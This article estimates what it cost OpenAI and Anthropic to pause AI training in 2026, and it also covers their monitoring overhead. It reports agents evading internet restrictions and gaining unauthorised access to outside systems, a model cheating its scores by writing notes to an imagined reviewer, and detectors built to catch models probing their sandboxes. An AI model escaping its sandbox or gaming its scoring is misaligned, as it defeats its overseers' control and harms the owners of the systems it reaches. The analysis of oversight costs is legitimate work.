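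The only dollar figure in the press was for investigating the July break-in, not for the pause. Outside experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing for the investigation. At $5.27 per GPU-hour, the price in Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, that money would rent 100,000 GPUs for between 8 and 28 hours. The two-week pause could have cost that little only if the halted runs were small or OpenAI found other work for nearly all their GPUs.

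### OpenAI's autumn halt

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions during a training task. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that staff stopped the run manually about two and a half hours after a person acknowledged the alert. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, and when it did not, staff were unsure whether they should stop it.

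Rules OpenAI had published a month earlier gave staff 30 minutes to show that a highest-priority alert was false; otherwise, they were supposed to pause the activity. If this alert was highest-priority, the pause came about two hours late.

OpenAI then decided to halt all its other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, according to a statement quoted in The Tribune. That count starts on the day of the incident, when OpenAI stopped only the one run. OpenAI has not said when it decided on the wider halt, but it had announced the decision by 27 September, when Business Standard published its report. The wider halt therefore lasted between four and 11 days.

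NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, which would make the pause 29 days long instead of the 11 that OpenAI counted and, at the same daily cost, the bill more than two and a half times as large. The date is probably a typing error for 20 September, which fits OpenAI's count. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. Anyone who estimated the cost before then, assuming the pause was still in force, would have reached a figure up to three times the actual cost.

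#### Researchers without their best models

The autumn halt included internal use of OpenAI's most capable models, at least where the models could use tools. OpenAI's researchers depend heavily on such models. According to OpenAI, by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of model output a day at customer prices, and AI agents were doing 3.1 working days of effort for every day of human work.

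If the halt took these agents away, researchers had to use weaker models or do the work themselves. There were eight working days between 21 and 30 September. For every 1,000 researchers, that comes to:

1,000 × $600 × 8 = $4.8 million

This figure is the price of the model output. The research the output would have supported could be worth much more, or very little if the weaker models were nearly as useful. The cost formula leaves out this kind of loss, which will grow as developers hand more of their research to AI.

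During the halt, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own configuration. The Straits Times reports that one flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool widely used on the web. The pause therefore led to repairs that benefit people outside OpenAI, which a calculation of idle GPU time would leave out.

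#### The run that OpenAI abandoned

OpenAI decided to give up the model rather than resume the affected run, even though its scoring system "already correctly penalised this behaviour", as Business Standard quotes the company.

Abandoning a run costs the developer all the GPU time the run has used, less the value of whatever the developer learned. At the SpaceX price, a run that had used 10,000 GPUs for a week would have cost about $9 million, and one that had used 100,000 GPUs for a month about $380 million. OpenAI has not disclosed the size or age of this run, but it described the system as a research model, which suggests a cost towards the lower end. If the problem arose during RL, OpenAI can reuse the pretrained model it started from to train a replacement.

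### Anthropic's paused environments

Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during outside tests. It paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. It also paused the higher-risk RL environments it was using to train unreleased models. An environment here means a type of task together with its sandbox and scoring.

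An RL run usually draws on many environments, so a developer can remove the risky ones and continue with the rest. Anthropic did not say whether any whole run stopped. If the runs continued, few GPUs would have been idle, and the main drawback would have been that the model got less practice at the paused tasks. This would be hard to see in any budget, though it might lower the model's test scores.

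In mid-August, Anthropic maintained that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused higher-risk environments for several weeks, almost certainly including the days when it made that argument. Both statements can be true if Anthropic used "pause" in August to mean stopping all of a model's training, not just its training in some environments.

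During the pause, Anthropic built a program to detect when a model probes the limits of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It designed the version for RL so that training would not reward a model for evading detection. Most RL had resumed by 31 August, but some environments were still waiting for human review and others for an improved version of the program.

#### Smaller halts earlier in the year

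Anthropic also described two earlier measures. In February it discarded three days of RL on a model called Mythos Preview, which had begun to earn high scores by cheating. One sign was that the model wrote notes to "the reviewer" in tasks where nobody had mentioned one. Engineers went back to a checkpoint from before the habit appeared, changed the environments and continued. For every 10,000 GPUs in the run, the three days would have cost:

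10,000 × 72 hours × $5.27 ≈ $3.8 million

The loss was small because engineers noticed the problem early. Three weeks of training would have cost seven times as much.

In April Anthropic stopped all changes to its RL environments for about a month because staff were adding environments faster than they could check them. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults such as broken tasks or scoring that a model could cheat, and reinstated each one after fixing it. Training can continue during such a freeze. The main loss is the new environments that staff would have built that month, and the benefit is that runs waste less GPU time on broken ones.

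Also in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers left pretraining or RL for a time to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer. Because these moves came before the July incidents, they are not part of the cost of the summer pause. At the $330,000 a year each that Cottier and colleagues estimated for 2024, 150 engineers cost between $8 million and $12 million over two to three months, but the features they did not build were the greater loss.

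### Costs that outlast a pause

Some of the spending that began around the pauses continues after training resumes. OpenAI now monitors all RL and evaluations that use tools, for every model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. It also monitors all tool use by Astra. Small detectors check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which use more compute.

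OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored. Inference means running a model to produce output, as the model servers do in an RL run. If an RL run divides its GPUs equally between trainer and servers, the overhead would be about 10% of the run's GPU time. A pretraining run would have almost none, because the model is not acting. Fortune described the figure as an additional 20% burden on "aspects of training", which a reader could easily mistake for 20% of the total training cost.

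Monitoring can cost more than a pause, even if it uses only 10% of GPU time. A developer that stops a run for 14 days and recovers half the value of the GPUs loses the equivalent of seven days of that run. Monitoring uses the same amount of GPU time after 70 days of training. Over a full year of training at this scale, it would cost about five times as much as the pause.

This comparison slightly overstates the new spending, because OpenAI was already monitoring its frontier RL runs in a simpler way. Adding the whole amount to the cost of the summer halt would also be wrong. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, and it would probably have needed them eventually.

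OpenAI does not plan to charge customers for the monitoring, a spokesperson said, according to The Next Web. The company did not say how much of its total computing it monitors, so outsiders cannot convert the 20% into a dollar amount.

Staff also still have work to do. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote about searching petabytes of logs (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes). In a review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that test AI safety measures, found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected the safeguards on its products, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

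### Estimates for OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI has disclosed only one input to the cost formula, the length of each pause, and the autumn figure is uncertain. Everything else in these estimates is an assumption.

The best clue to the number of GPUs affected is the size of the Astra run. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was the company's first on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026). The halts may have affected fewer GPUs or several runs at once. The article says at one point that the model used about 100,000 server racks, but at 72 GPUs each that would be 7.2 million GPUs, so the writer probably confused racks with GPUs.

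The summer estimates use 25,000, 100,000 and 200,000 halted GPUs. The autumn estimates use twice as many, because that halt covered evaluation and internal use as well as training. The highest figure, 400,000, matches the number of GPUs OpenAI plans to bring into use for later models, so it is best read as a ceiling.

The low price is the purchase cost of a B300 spread over four years, the middle price comes from Anthropic's SpaceX contract, and the high price comes from the B300 rental index for November. The low estimates use August's figure of 85% for the share recovered. Each estimate also includes a one-day test before the restart, as in the B300 example. Amounts are rounded and in millions of dollars.

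| Estimate | GPUs halted | Days | Price per GPU-hour | Value recovered | Idle GPU time | One-day test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer, low | 25,000 | 14 | $2.63 | 85% | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Summer, middle | 100,000 | 14 | $5.27 | 50% | 89 | 6 | 95 |
| Summer, high | 200,000 | 14 | $7.19 | none | 483 | 0 | 483 |
| Autumn, low | 50,000 | 4 | $2.63 | 85% | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Autumn, middle | 200,000 | 7 | $5.27 | 50% | 89 | 13 | 101 |
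| Autumn, high | 400,000 | 11 | $7.19 | none | 759 | 0 | 759 |

The middle estimates are about $100 million per pause, but they are only guesses at the order of magnitude. $100 million is less than two days of Anthropic's spending on computing in the second quarter of 2026.

The high estimates are unlikely because they assume that every halted GPU sat idle, whereas in August OpenAI's researchers found other uses for most of the restricted GPUs within a week. The low estimates optimistically assume that OpenAI reused GPUs as successfully in broad halts as it did when it restricted a single group of models, and that the other work was worth as much as the work it replaced.

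Most of the uncertainty comes from the GPU count and the share of value lost. In the summer estimates, the highest GPU count is eight times the lowest, and the share of value lost varies nearly sevenfold, from 15% to 100%. The rental price varies less than threefold, so a GPU count from OpenAI would improve the estimate much more than better price data.

The table leaves out the extra time that OpenAI held back its large RL run. If that run was waiting for 100,000 GPUs, another 10 to 25 days would have cost $63 million to $158 million at the SpaceX price with half the value recovered, or $19 million to $47 million with 85% recovered. The lower range seems more plausible, since most of this waiting came after 7 August, when OpenAI's figures show GPUs moving quickly to other models. Either way, the hold may have cost about as much as the two-week pause that received most of the attention.

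The estimates also leave out extra staff costs, the abandoned run, the researchers' lost use of the models, and any sales or lead over competitors that OpenAI lost by releasing models later.

OpenAI could narrow these ranges without revealing the size of its clusters. It already tracks each model group's weekly GPU use, and it published the changes for August as percentages. The same percentages for the two weeks of the summer pause and the days before 1 October would show how much of the halted capacity was used for other work. Other developers would benefit at least as much from knowing how many runs resumed from a saved checkpoint and whether they performed as before. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic included this in its accounts of the pauses.
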